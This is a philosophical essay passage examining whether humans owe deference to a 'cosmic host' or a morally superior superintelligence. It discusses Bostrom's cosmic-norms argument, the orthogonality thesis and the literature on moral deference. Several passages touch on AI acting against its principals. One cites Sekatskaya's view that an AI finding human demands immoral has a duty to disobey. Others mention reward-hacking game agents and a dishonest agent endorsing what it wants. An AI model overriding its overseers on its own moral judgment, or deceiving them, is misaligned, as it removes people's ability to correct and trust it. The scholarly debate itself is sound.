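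Members that never meet would have to cooperate by reasoning about each other. In *Acausal normalcy* ("acausal" here means without causal contact), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that this is easier than it sounds. Two civilisations that tried to simulate each other would face an endless regress, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. Critch thinks they could instead write out arguments about which norms all such reasoners would accept, and that moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. Readers of his post compared the idea to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. One reader pointed out that this works only among agents whose decisions are closely linked, which may leave out most of the cosmos.

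### Four grounds for respecting cosmic norms

Bostrom offers one prudential and three moral grounds for respecting whatever norms the host has.

The prudential reason to conform is that what happens to us may depend on whether we do. The 2022 notes illustrate this with a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. Only the junior manager can affect the worker directly, but the worker would still be wise to keep track of what the senior manager wants, because it will influence how the junior manager responds. This influence, like the threat of punishment in the valley, does not give the senior manager authority.

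Bostrom calls his first moral ground *constitutive*. Cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. Violating them would then be wrong in the same direct way that breaking a promise is.

On the *derivative* ground, ordinary moral reasons for deferring, complying or cooperating may apply to cosmic norms, whether or not those norms are themselves part of morality. Bostrom's three best-known examples are of this kind. A traveller in a sleeping compartment leaves the window open because the other passengers have asked him to, a guest follows the rules of the house even when they seem odd or misguided, and a new immigrant obeys laws that she thinks are mildly harmful, had no part in making, and could break without detection. In Enoch's terms, the particular request, rule or law triggers a general moral reason, such as a reason to respect other people's homes.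 The demands are also modest, since nobody asks the guest to give up his livelihood and the immigrant thinks the laws are only mildly harmful.

The *epistemic* ground applies if moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants. Bostrom asks why a species with our peculiar evolutionary path and troubled history would be better at finding moral truths than a typical member of the host, which surpasses us in almost every other field. Whether anyone should defer to a moral expert is a separate dispute, but even if we should, the host has not told us its views. Bostrom admits that our own thinking may be our only access to them. He suggests that it would still help to imagine how a disinterested observer, or beings with different evolutionary origins, would see a moral dispute.

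He also suggests keeping our options open until we hear from the host or come closer to being its equals, but he sees a risk in waiting. People who don't know how strong they are have a prudential reason to support norms that protect everybody. A later humanity that knew its own strength might lose that reason, and would then respect the norms only if it had moral motives.

The constitutive and epistemic grounds correspond to the two sides of the Euthyphro dilemma. On the constitutive ground, farming the valley could be wrong because the host's norms forbid it, whereas on the epistemic ground, the host would oppose farming the valley because it had discovered that doing so is wrong. Bostrom presents these as alternatives, so someone unsure what morality is can give some weight to both, but they can't both explain why the same act is wrong.

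### Morality as slightly idealised praise and blame

The constitutive ground is easier to understand given Bostrom's view of morality. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* starts with how people come to have norms. A person builds a mental model that warns her when she is about to do something that would make others angry. Groups then develop norms by explicit or implicit agreement, including requirements to punish violators with gossip or exclusion. Powerful and prestigious people have more say in the process. Bostrom sees no sharp line between morality, law and custom. People enforce morality with anger and feel remorse when they violate it, whereas they enforce custom with disdain and feel only embarrassment.

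In his view, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its pattern of praise and blame if we idealised that pattern slightly. These may differ from the rules its members would endorse, because people can misdescribe their own norms. The pattern needs idealising because people sometimes blame others by mistake. If villagers condemn a woman for poisoning a well when she was actually in the next valley, their condemnation depends on an error of fact, so it does not show that she broke any norm.

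Bostrom idealises only slightly because he wants norms to predict how people will react. The woman's neighbours may listen if she points out that she was elsewhere, but she cannot make them reflect carefully for a million years, so knowing that they would then forgive her would not help her much.

This account allows for moral facts, and Bostrom says that moral realism is therefore true on some definitions. It would not be true on the narrower definition used here, which requires moral facts to be independent of minds.

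Bostrom considers what happens when communities disagree. If a blue community's norm is to favour blue people and a green community's norm is to favour green people, each may be right about what its own members should do. The problem is harder if each community thinks *everybody* ought to favour its own people exclusively. If the communities rarely meet, Bostrom thinks they could treat their words for "ought" as having different meanings. If they interact a great deal, he suggests saying that the correct view is the one that would prevail under slightly idealised conditions, and that both are wrong if neither would prevail. It would be sensible for them to work out shared norms.

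### The hierarchy of norms and higher morality

Communities have their own norms and belong to larger communities with norms of their own, as a family belongs to a society and a society to humanity. Bostrom conjectures that the cosmic host's norms may be at the top of this hierarchy, and he calls that level "higher morality".

Bostrom expects the host's norms to be much more idealised than ours in one respect, because its members probably have superintelligence and so can work out where very long reflection would lead. He expects them to be less idealised in another, because the members may have had time to bring their behaviour closer to what their norms require than humans have.

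People would have to pay attention to both local and higher norms. They can't ignore local norms, which affect them immediately. Bostrom compares someone caught between the two to a diplomat who needs sayings such as "Render unto Caesar". A person accused of breaking a local rule could argue that it conflicts with a higher one, but Bostrom doubts that this would persuade her accusers if they had to reflect for very long to see the point.

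The hierarchy solves a problem for Bostrom's account. If morality were only the slightly idealised opinions of one's community, a lone opponent of slavery would be mistaken whenever her society would still approve of slavery after slight idealisation. Bostrom considers a religious dissenter whose moral views differ from her community's, and says that higher morality could make her right "in a sense" even if the community would still disagree with her after such idealisation.

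However, nobody could appeal to any standard beyond the host's norms. If its settled norms approved of slavery, opponents of slavery would be mistaken. A defender might reply that the host would change its mind if it reflected longer, and that the norms it would then accept are the ones that count. This is probably the best reply, but it bases the norms' authority on ideal reflection rather than on the host's dominance.

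### What Bostrom concludes about building superintelligence

In the 2024 draft, Bostrom concludes that humans have reason to ensure that any superintelligence they build or become is a good cosmic citizen. He compares this to parents raising their children to be good citizens. A cosmic citizen could have some say in the norms, but it should not decide for itself how much. The cosmic order might give equal votes to persons or to civilisations, or more votes to those that are older, are more powerful or have more energy. He thinks we ought not to choose the scheme that seems fairest to us and insist on it no matter what.

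He also thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. At present humans know little about cosmic norms and can affect almost nothing beyond one planet. A superintelligence would be better at finding out what the norms are and at acting on them. (How machines would actually weigh such norms is an empirical question, and *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes early tests on current language models.)

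Bostrom expects a delay of some decades in building superintelligence to matter little to the host in itself, but he thinks the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that superintelligence never gets built. For example, he thinks a six-month worldwide moratorium imposed by governments is more likely to become permanent than a six-month pause by the leading developer to check its safety measures. The developer's pause will tend to end when competitors catch up, whereas the moratorium's supporters and the agencies that enforce it may grow stronger and extend it. He finds it very unclear whether delay would give the eventual superintelligence a character that the host would like better.

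The host's wishes could also conflict with ours about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Human goals don't require unlimited resources. Bostrom says we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, although the expected number is the same. An AI with human goals might therefore compete less for resources than a misaligned one, and the host might prefer that we succeed. But if failures of alignment nearly always produced machines with the same goal, and the host consisted mostly of such machines, it might prefer that we fail. Bostrom does not recommend failing, but this possibility is a good test of his view, because humans would want a very strong argument before sacrificing their own future to suit the host.

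Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, but says only that it may support norms we can have reason to respect. He adds that the draft does not cover everything relevant to an overall judgement.

### How many assumptions the argument needs

Only one of several routes has to be real for a host to exist. For its norms to guide us, a whole ladder of assumptions has to hold:

1. The members of the host are rational in some sense that makes talk of agreements appropriate.
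2. At least some of them can coordinate across enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens in places like ours.
4. Those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons.
5. We, or the machines we build, can find out what the preferences are.

If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This example is only illustrative, but it shows that a duty to follow the host's norms can be unlikely even if the host probably exists.

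Some of the assumptions are doubtful. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, which makes bargaining slow and promises hard to check. Members could instead coordinate by reasoning about each other, but their minds might be too different for this to work. Advanced civilisations might also stay at home and care little about anyone else, or hide for fear of attack. They might also refrain on principle from influencing younger civilisations, to let them develop in their own way.

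Bostrom replies that cosmic cooperation seems well worth some investment even if it has only a small chance of working. One good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into the house, he writes, is "to play C with the great unknown". C stands for "cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to. He does not think this commits anyone to calculating the value of a bee's life and devoting themselves to saving bees.

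That seems right for acts that require little sacrifice. A 17% chance is plenty to justify carrying a bee to the window. But villagers who depend on the valley for food would not be justified in going hungry on that chance, at least without some idea of what it would achieve. The argument also can't rely on stakes so enormous that a tiny probability is enough, since we could as easily imagine a host that punished people for rescuing bees. Bostrom lists this sort of problem, known as Pascal's mugging, among the questions his approach has yet to answer.

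### Norms and domination

A norm is a standard that several parties expect one another to keep, and maintain through mutual restraint or the ability to hold each other to it. If a rule exists only because one party can impose it with almost no effort or risk, it is domination. A rule against farming valleys might therefore be a norm among the kingdoms and domination for the villagers. If a kingdom ignored the rule and ploughed up the villagers' valley, the other kingdoms could hold it to the rule, but the villagers could do nothing.

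This distinction doesn't affect the prudential ground, because provoking a dominating power is just as unwise as provoking a cooperating one. It does weaken the derivative ground, because reasons to cooperate are strongest when the other side also restrains itself, and the villagers don't know that it does. If it doesn't, they are in the same position as the subjects of Hobbes's irresistible ruler, whose power gave them no duty to obey.

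Bostrom anticipates part of the problem when he asks whether his account, on which the powerful have more influence over norms, comes too close to the saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise. For example, an elite group might offer ordinary people a deal to win their support against a rival group, or influential people who care about the weak might act on their behalf. He also thinks humans may be entitled to some say in the cosmic norms, though perhaps a very modest one. A good argument might count no matter who made it, but a mere preference would need some influence behind it, which a generous member of the host could donate. If the villagers had this kind of say, it would be misleading to call the rules domination.

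Cannon is more optimistic. He argues that intelligences of roughly equal power tend to cooperate, and that cooperation taken to its limit is practically indistinguishable from compassion. But humans are nowhere near equal in power to the host, and its members can treat one another well while treating outsiders badly. A similar difficulty arises in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, where Critch (2026) looks for moral verdicts that a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if they were all trying to give the same answer. In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness*, a reader objected that some civilisations might find "Is stealing bad?" an unnatural question, and might agree instead that stealing from the ingroup is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

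The best reply is that powerful beings may not know how powerful they are. Bostrom notes that simulation hypotheses make civilisations unsure of their place in the cosmos and their relation to other beings. A member of the host that might itself live in a simulation has a reason to support a norm of protecting the weak, in case it turns out to be weak. This argument is quite good, but one reader of *Acausal normalcy* doubted that such uncertainty would fully cancel out differences in power, and a very powerful being could be fairly sure that it outranked humans. Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives humans grounds for hoping that the host will treat them decently, which does not establish a duty to obey it.

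Domination also threatens the constitutive ground. If the strong shape the norms and the norms determine what is right, then cruelty to the weak would apparently have been permissible if people had adopted the norm "might makes right". Bostrom replies that "wrong" may be a *rigid designator*, the philosopher Saul Kripke's term for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. For example, "water" refers to H2O even when we talk about an imaginary world with some other liquid in its rivers. If "wrong" works like this, the sentence "cruelty to the weak is not wrong" might be true in the language of people who had adopted "might makes right", but it would be false in ours, even when we are talking about their world.

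This reply protects the weak, but it also limits the moral authority of the cosmic host. If "wrong" refers rigidly to what human norms condemn, then a cosmic norm that permitted cruelty to humans would not make the cruelty right either. Cosmic norms would count as morality only in the host's language. To avoid this, Bostrom would have to say that the human word "wrong" has always referred to the norms at the top of the hierarchy. He does suggest that higher morality may include unchanging structures that are more independent of anyone's interests and actions. But the more independent these structures are, the less they reflect the host's preferences.

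### Guessing at unknown norms

People trying to respect the cosmic host seem to be playing the sort of guessing game that Robert Adams complained about.

Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming local instances of things the host is likely to care about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest, peaceful and willing to learn. He thinks we should also secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms, and he tentatively suggests that this might mean preventing existential risks and building AI. Even if the norms are very abstract, he suggests that they may have a short version anyone can understand, such as "Loving kindness". *Acausal normalcy* partly answers Adams's complaint. It argues that nearly every civilisation would prefer norms it could discover in the time others expected it to take, so the norms are probably tolerant of those who are still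 working them out.

But the most believable guesses about the host's norms concern things people already had reason to do. The villagers do not need to know about any kingdoms to see that they should be kind to each other and to passing strangers. Guesses that go beyond ordinary morality, such as the one about collecting resources for the cosmos, depend much more on what the host is like. So we seem unable to guess the host's norms in the cases where they would change what we should do.

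Bostrom could answer that an additional reason still matters, particularly for people who would otherwise ignore the interests of strangers. He could also say that the right attitude does not depend on knowing the details. A visitor who doesn't know a foreign country's customs can still be polite, watch what other people do, and avoid making a scene. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the proposal. But the visitor soon learns how people behave by watching them, which humanity cannot do because it has nobody to watch.

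### Guests who never chose to enter

The guest accepted an invitation and can go home when he likes, and the immigrant chose to move to the country whose laws she now obeys. But humans did not choose to enter the cosmos and can't leave it. We can test how much this matters by removing the choice from the examples.

Suppose a man falls asleep by the road, and strangers carry him to a house, where he wakes up. He should not break the crockery or read the owner's letters, because they belong to somebody else. If the house has a rule that everyone must wear blue at dinner, he might follow it out of politeness, but he hardly has a duty to. If the owner then locks the doors, the man is a prisoner and may reasonably stop caring what colour he wears. He still has reason to respect the owner's property and privacy, but he mostly loses his reason to follow odd and misguided rules, and the example was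 useful to Bostrom because of that reason.

The comparison with an immigrant is stronger. Many of us think that people born in a country have as much duty to obey its laws as those who chose to move there. If that is right, choosing to enter can't fully explain the duty. People who defend such a duty often say that citizens benefit from everyone else's obedience and should do their share, that they have a vote, or that fair institutions deserve support. The villagers would need to know that something similar was true of the kingdoms. Perhaps it is, since a rule against interfering with weaker peoples might be the only reason that no kingdom has conquered the valley. Even so, it is doubtful that people owe much for benefits they never asked for and don't know they receive.

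The sleeping compartment example does not depend on the traveller having chosen to be there. Even if somebody had locked him in with the other passengers, he should take account of their wish for fresh air. But they should also take account of his being cold, so the example supports mutual consideration more than deference by one side.

Who counts as the guest also depends on what the host is. Simulators own the house, in a sense, but the people in a simulation were born there, so they are more like the owner's children than guests, and as Swan argued, children eventually grow up. Civilisations in distant galaxies are more like people from another street. If they came to Earth, they would be the visitors, and the rule about respecting other people's houses would apply to them. A superintelligence built by humans would also be arriving where people already live.

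Bostrom's best reply is that he is mainly concerned with what humanity does next. He recommends humility and deference "when approaching to join the cosmic host". A civilisation that sends a superintelligence out to settle other stars chooses to go where others may have claims, so it would be something like an immigrant. The immigrant example therefore regains much of its force for settlers, but none for villagers who stay where they are. The villagers' position might even improve if the host has norms, because *Acausal normalcy* proposes, as a candidate norm, that alien civilisations should get our consent before visiting Earth. Under such a norm, the kingdoms across the sea would have to ask the villagers before doing anything about the valley.

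## Authority from superior moral knowledge, if moral realism is true

In one version of the valley story, the agent is wiser than the villagers about right and wrong and has concluded that farming the valley would be wrong. The villagers then seem to have the same sort of reason to trust the agent that a patient has to trust a doctor. Bostrom's epistemic ground for respecting cosmic norms relied on this thought. The full argument has four premises:

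1. Some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. An agent vastly more capable than humans knows these truths better than humans do.
3. The agent's goals follow what it knows about morality.
4. People ought to defer to those who know better.

If all four claims are true, people ought to defer to the superior agent's goals. This argument is much more attractive than the one from irresistible power because it doesn't depend on the agent's strength. It also requires a good deal more, because the agent must know what is right, care about it, and be someone the villagers ought to follow.

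### Whether there are moral truths to know

The first premise is moral realism, which is fairly popular among metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality). Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

The argument could probably work with something weaker than moral realism. It needs moral questions to have answers that do not depend on who is asked, and some constructivists think they do. Christine Korsgaard holds that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's categorical imperative. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that an act that violates the imperative is then wrong from everybody's standpoint. A superior agent could know more than the villagers about that kind of truth too. Sharon Street's constructivism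 helps the argument less, because it makes an agent's reasons depend on the values that agent already has.

### Whether capability brings moral knowledge

We might expect someone who is good at reasoning and learning in general to be good at moral reasoning too. Dung illustrates this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, and that most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left. Werner Heisenberg is the striking exception. I don't think this shows much, because many of those who left were Jewish, and people don't need exceptional intelligence to see what is wrong with a government that is persecuting them.

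Peter Railton has a better argument, which Dung discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it would be hard to remove an agent's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. But psychopaths are human, and an agent with a different history might have acquired its intelligence in some other way.

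In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly solve the same mathematical problem will reach the same result. She infers only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about moral values, because it is an open question what those values are and how anyone discovers them.

Her caution seems right, because intelligence may not supply the starting points that moral reasoning needs. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a man called Urkel who understands every ethical theory and can work out what follows from any set of moral axioms, but has no moral intuitions, so no axiom ever strikes him as true. A superior agent might be like Urkel, only much cleverer. Or it might be like Howell's Alastair, who has strong intuitions and makes everyone who disagrees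 with him look silly, but is wrong because of a subtle mistake. More intelligence might help Alastair find his mistake, or it might only make him harder to refute.

The second premise also depends on how difficult morality is. *Ethics how hard can it be* (2025) considers whether people have easier access to moral truth than to other truths. If they do, realists have to explain why, and a superior agent has less of an advantage. The villagers already know that cruelty is wrong. The agent is more likely to outdo them on questions that are hard because the facts are complicated, such as how farming the valley would affect people downstream in two hundred years. How well this describes actual minds is an empirical question.

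### Whether an agent that knows what is right will want it

The main challenge to the third premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips turns the whole world, including the people, into paperclips.

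In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that people who worry about a paperclip-making superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They assume that it surpasses humans in virtually every domain when they explain why it would escape human control, but they treat intelligence as mere skill at achieving goals when they explain why it might want only paperclips. Ethics is one of those domains, so an agent that was better than humans at everything would be better at ethics, and it would surely work out that paperclips are not worth killing for. Humans can reconsider their goals, so it would be odd if a far more intelligent agent could not.

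Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from *goals*, and allows that moral reasoning may be part of intelligence. The paperclip maximiser might write the world's best ethics papers and be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it. Dung compares it to someone who wants his football team to win. If that person stopped wanting this, he might join the other team, and his own team would be less likely to win. His present goal therefore gives him a reason to keep it.

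In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) defends the thesis in much the same way, but describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and promises to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. So a superior agent can have reasons to change its final goal that have nothing to do with morality.

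One might object that people change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung answers that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as the drive to eat, which we do not revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers put other things ahead of eating. He also answers that machines may differ from us, and he has some evidence. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and can train a system to be excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose, including a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles picking up points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves it open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under almost any reward.

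### What would have to hold together

Häggström admits that his defence would fail if three disputed claims were all true:

- *Realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
- *Cognitivism* (in his sense): any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- *Internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination of the three claims "the Moral Realism Tall Order". It would also make his own reasoning circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that an AI that did this could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this reply assumes an intelligent agent can have such a goal and keep it, which the three claims together would rule out.

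In its strong form, internalism says that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Many internalists claim this only of people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superior agent might be neither.

Even the strong form of internalism does not help. Dung considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say she is not really making moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They would say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

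Internalism supports the third premise, but in a way that makes the second harder to establish. If knowing what is right guarantees caring about it, then an agent that doesn't care lacks that knowledge, and the villagers cannot infer from a brilliant lecture on ethics that the agent has the kind of moral knowledge that would guide its goals. The combination of realism and internalism is also less popular than realism alone. About 41% of the metaethicists in the survey favoured internalism and about 45% rejected it, and Dung thinks realists are particularly likely to reject it.

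### Petersen's case for convergence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that intelligence might lead to good goals by another route. He starts by noting that it is hard to say exactly what a paperclip maximiser should maximise. For example, it is unclear whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too flimsy to hold paper or if nobody is left to use it. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

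Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by aiming at *coherence*, which means adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. He is answering an argument, which goes back to David Hume, that such learning is impossible. If the machine revises its goal because the goal fails some standard, that standard was already its real goal, and if it revises the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen thinks people aim at coherence when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge did when he came to prefer good cheer to money.

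A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. She books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. To overcome her future self's resistance, she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

Machines can copy and split themselves, so a machine may find no sharp line between its own future self and a separate successor that pursues the same goal. Petersen argues that the same is true of the machine and its designers. It is their successor, so their goals are relevant to what its own goal is. They wanted paperclips that people could use, and the machine would interpret its goal accordingly. The designers in turn inherited goals from others, again with no sharp lines between them. The machine would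 therefore look for a coherent way to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

I doubt the step in Petersen's argument from the designers' goals to the machine's. A machine could study its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without coming to care about anything else they wanted. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula might seek to maximise suffering. He also admits that the argument does not cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify in full, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact size, shape and alloy. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical. The villagers also cannot rely on the argument for reassurance about a distant civilisation, which has no human designers whose goals it might inherit.

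### Voluntary alignment, and what morality might require

Sekatskaya argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will voluntarily align itself with objective moral values, whatever its designers want. It would disagree with humans only where humans have got those values wrong. But she also says that recognising an obligation is "fundamentally different from being necessitated" to fulfil it. Moral agents can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics, and that is why we praise and blame them. This seems true, and it weakens her prediction. People who know they ought to keep a promise sometimes break it, and a free superintelligence could do the same.

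Even if the agent does what morality requires, the result might be dreadful for humans. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) where Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that followed it would convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far less efficient, so everyone would die. Bostrom proposed letting almost all of the accessible universe become hedonium and keeping one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for us.

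Dung says that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Most people would sooner conclude that the theory had gone wrong, which is sensible, particularly when the argument comes from someone who stands to gain from our extinction. But a realist can't rule out that the moral truth is unwelcome, and deferring to the agent requires accepting at least some moral judgments that conflict with our own.

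### Whether to defer to moral experts

We rely on experts all the time, and usually nobody minds. Moral expertise seems different. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argued that this is awkward for realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the puzzle with two examples. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert has told him so. John believes that eating meat is permissible because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, has told him so, and he has no other grounds. John's belief seems suspicious and Luc's does not. Yet if there are moral facts as independent of us as the location of Tartu, some people should know them better than others, and it should be just as sensible to rely on those people. (The contrast is not peculiar to philosophers: Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust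 Moral Testimony?*, confirmed in an empirical study that people think differently about moral and descriptive testimony.)

The puzzle threatens two premises of the argument from superior knowledge. If John's deference really is wrong, the fourth premise looks false. And if realism implies that his deference should not be wrong, the unease about it counts against the first premise. McGrath calls the puzzle formidable but does not claim that it refutes realism.

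The puzzle might not apply to deferring to a superior agent, because McGrath restricts it to *pure* moral deference, in which neither person has a better mind or a better grasp of the non-moral facts. When one person is thinking more clearly, deference can be proper, as when a teacher who is furious with a disruptive student asks a calmer colleague what grade the student's paper deserves. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that John's belief is suspicious because he is deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than he is. The villagers are not the agent's peers, so if this explanation is correct, they need not feel as uneasy as John should, provided that the agent's advantage extends to morality.

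Howell thinks the unease would remain. He imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Even if we knew the app was reliable, something would seem wrong with a person who looked up whether to eat a steak and simply believed the answer. Howell still thinks that young children and sociopaths should defer, and that for ordinary adults the risk of acting wrongly may nearly always outweigh whatever is lost by deferring. But he claims it would have been better to know the answer without deferring.

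Alison Hills has an influential account of what people lose by deferring on moral questions. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she discusses the possibility that people should try to gain and use moral *understanding* instead of trusting testimony. As Howell reports her view, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words, draw the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same in similar cases. A villager who knows only that the agent disapproves of farming the valley can't do these things, so she would not know whether she may graze goats there or farm the next valley.

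This loss is real, but ignoring the agent would not repair it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but replies to Hills that relying on testimony may therefore be less than ideal without being bad, and that people would not obviously understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. The agent could also explain itself. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when the speaker and hearer cooperate and the hearer does not merely defer. The villagers could reasonably ask for an explanation first and defer only on what they could not follow.

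Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with moral deference. He imagines Urkel, who can explain and apply basic moral judgements better than anybody once someone tells him which are true, yet still seems to lack something. Ursula is hopeless at explaining her actions, but there is much to admire in her because she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell concludes that the problem with deference is its isolation from character. A generous person notices when others need help and is glad to give it. Someone who helps because an app says so may sincerely want to get morality right, but is relying on the app instead of on generosity.

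Howell also distinguishes three kinds of deference, and the villagers could accept some and refuse others. In *empirical* deference, they would trust the agent about facts that matter morally, such as whether ploughing hurts some creature in the soil. In *derivative* deference, they would let it weigh values they already hold, such as feeding their children against keeping a promise to their ancestors. In *foundational* deference, they would adopt a value they had never held because the agent told them to. Howell finds the first kind unproblematic and the last the most troubling. The agent's advantage is also easiest to believe in the first kind, because there it means knowing more facts.

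*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) gives the most direct support for the fourth premise. Enoch argues that people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal, so deferring to a moral expert who is more likely to be right can be admirable and even morally required. He agrees that something about deferring remains "fishy", and traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. We expect a person to care about the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as the suffering of a frightened animal, and not only about doing whatever is right. A villager who defers may care only about doing whatever is right. But she may also do less harm, which seems to me more important.

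### How much an endorsement is worth

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference applies this thought to machines. As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* states it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The principle is a heuristic, and EA Forum traces it to *Superintelligence*. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, prefer a principle of epistemic *heed*: people should exercise their own reason as much as they can while heeding what a superintelligence tells them. ("Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.)

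Both principles leave a practical problem because the villagers have no access to the agent's beliefs. They have only what it says and what it seems to want, which may not reflect its moral judgement.

Suppose the agent endorses burning down the house of a neighbour who refuses to leave the valley. Before hearing this, a villager gives the act a 0.3 chance of being right. Let *q* be the probability that the endorsement is an honest moral judgement. The agent's honest judgements are correct 95% of the time. Otherwise, the agent is equally likely to endorse the act or not, whether or not the act is right.

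Take *q* = 0.5. If the act is right, the agent endorses it with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725. If the act is wrong, the probability is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the act is right, given the endorsement, is

(0.3 × 0.725) / (0.3 × 0.725 + 0.7 × 0.275) ≈ 0.53.

The same calculation gives the other results:

| Chance that the endorsement is honest (*q*) | Accuracy when honest | Chance that the act is right |
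|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.56 |

Reducing an agent's error rate in honest judgements from one in twenty to one in a thousand makes mistakes fifty times less likely, but at *q* = 0.5 it raises the villager's confidence only from 0.53 to 0.56. Perfect accuracy would raise it only to 0.5625. Doubt about whether the agent's goals follow its moral knowledge limits how much its capability can add to the villager's confidence. To raise that limit, the villager needs evidence about the agent's motives.

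Treating the dishonest case as a coin toss may also be too generous. If a dishonest agent endorses whatever it wants done and wants the house destroyed, it will always endorse burning it. With *q* = 0.5 and 95% accuracy, the chance that the act is right then falls to about 0.44.

Even 0.80 might not be enough. If "right" means only that burning the house is permissible, the villager avoids all risk of wrongdoing by leaving it alone. Enoch's duty to minimise that risk would support burning the house only if the agent's view were that she *must* burn it. It is much easier to justify following a prohibition that harms nobody than to justify harming someone on the agent's word. If the agent says that farming the valley is wrong and the villagers have enough food from elsewhere, they can stay out without wronging anybody, so a modest *q* may be enough to make deferring sensible.

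### Knowing what is right and having a right to be obeyed

Suppose the villagers somehow become certain that the agent is honest and almost never mistaken. That makes it a theoretical authority on right and wrong, but its expertise alone does not give it the right to command them.

The agent's moral knowledge also would not give it a claim to be followed when it is wrong. Sekatskaya holds that an AI that found human demands to conflict with moral truth would have a duty to disobey them. Humans who find that a superior agent's demands conflict with moral truth must have the same duty. Given the agent's record, they should check their reasoning very carefully before acting on it, but if they were right, they would not be defying an authority.

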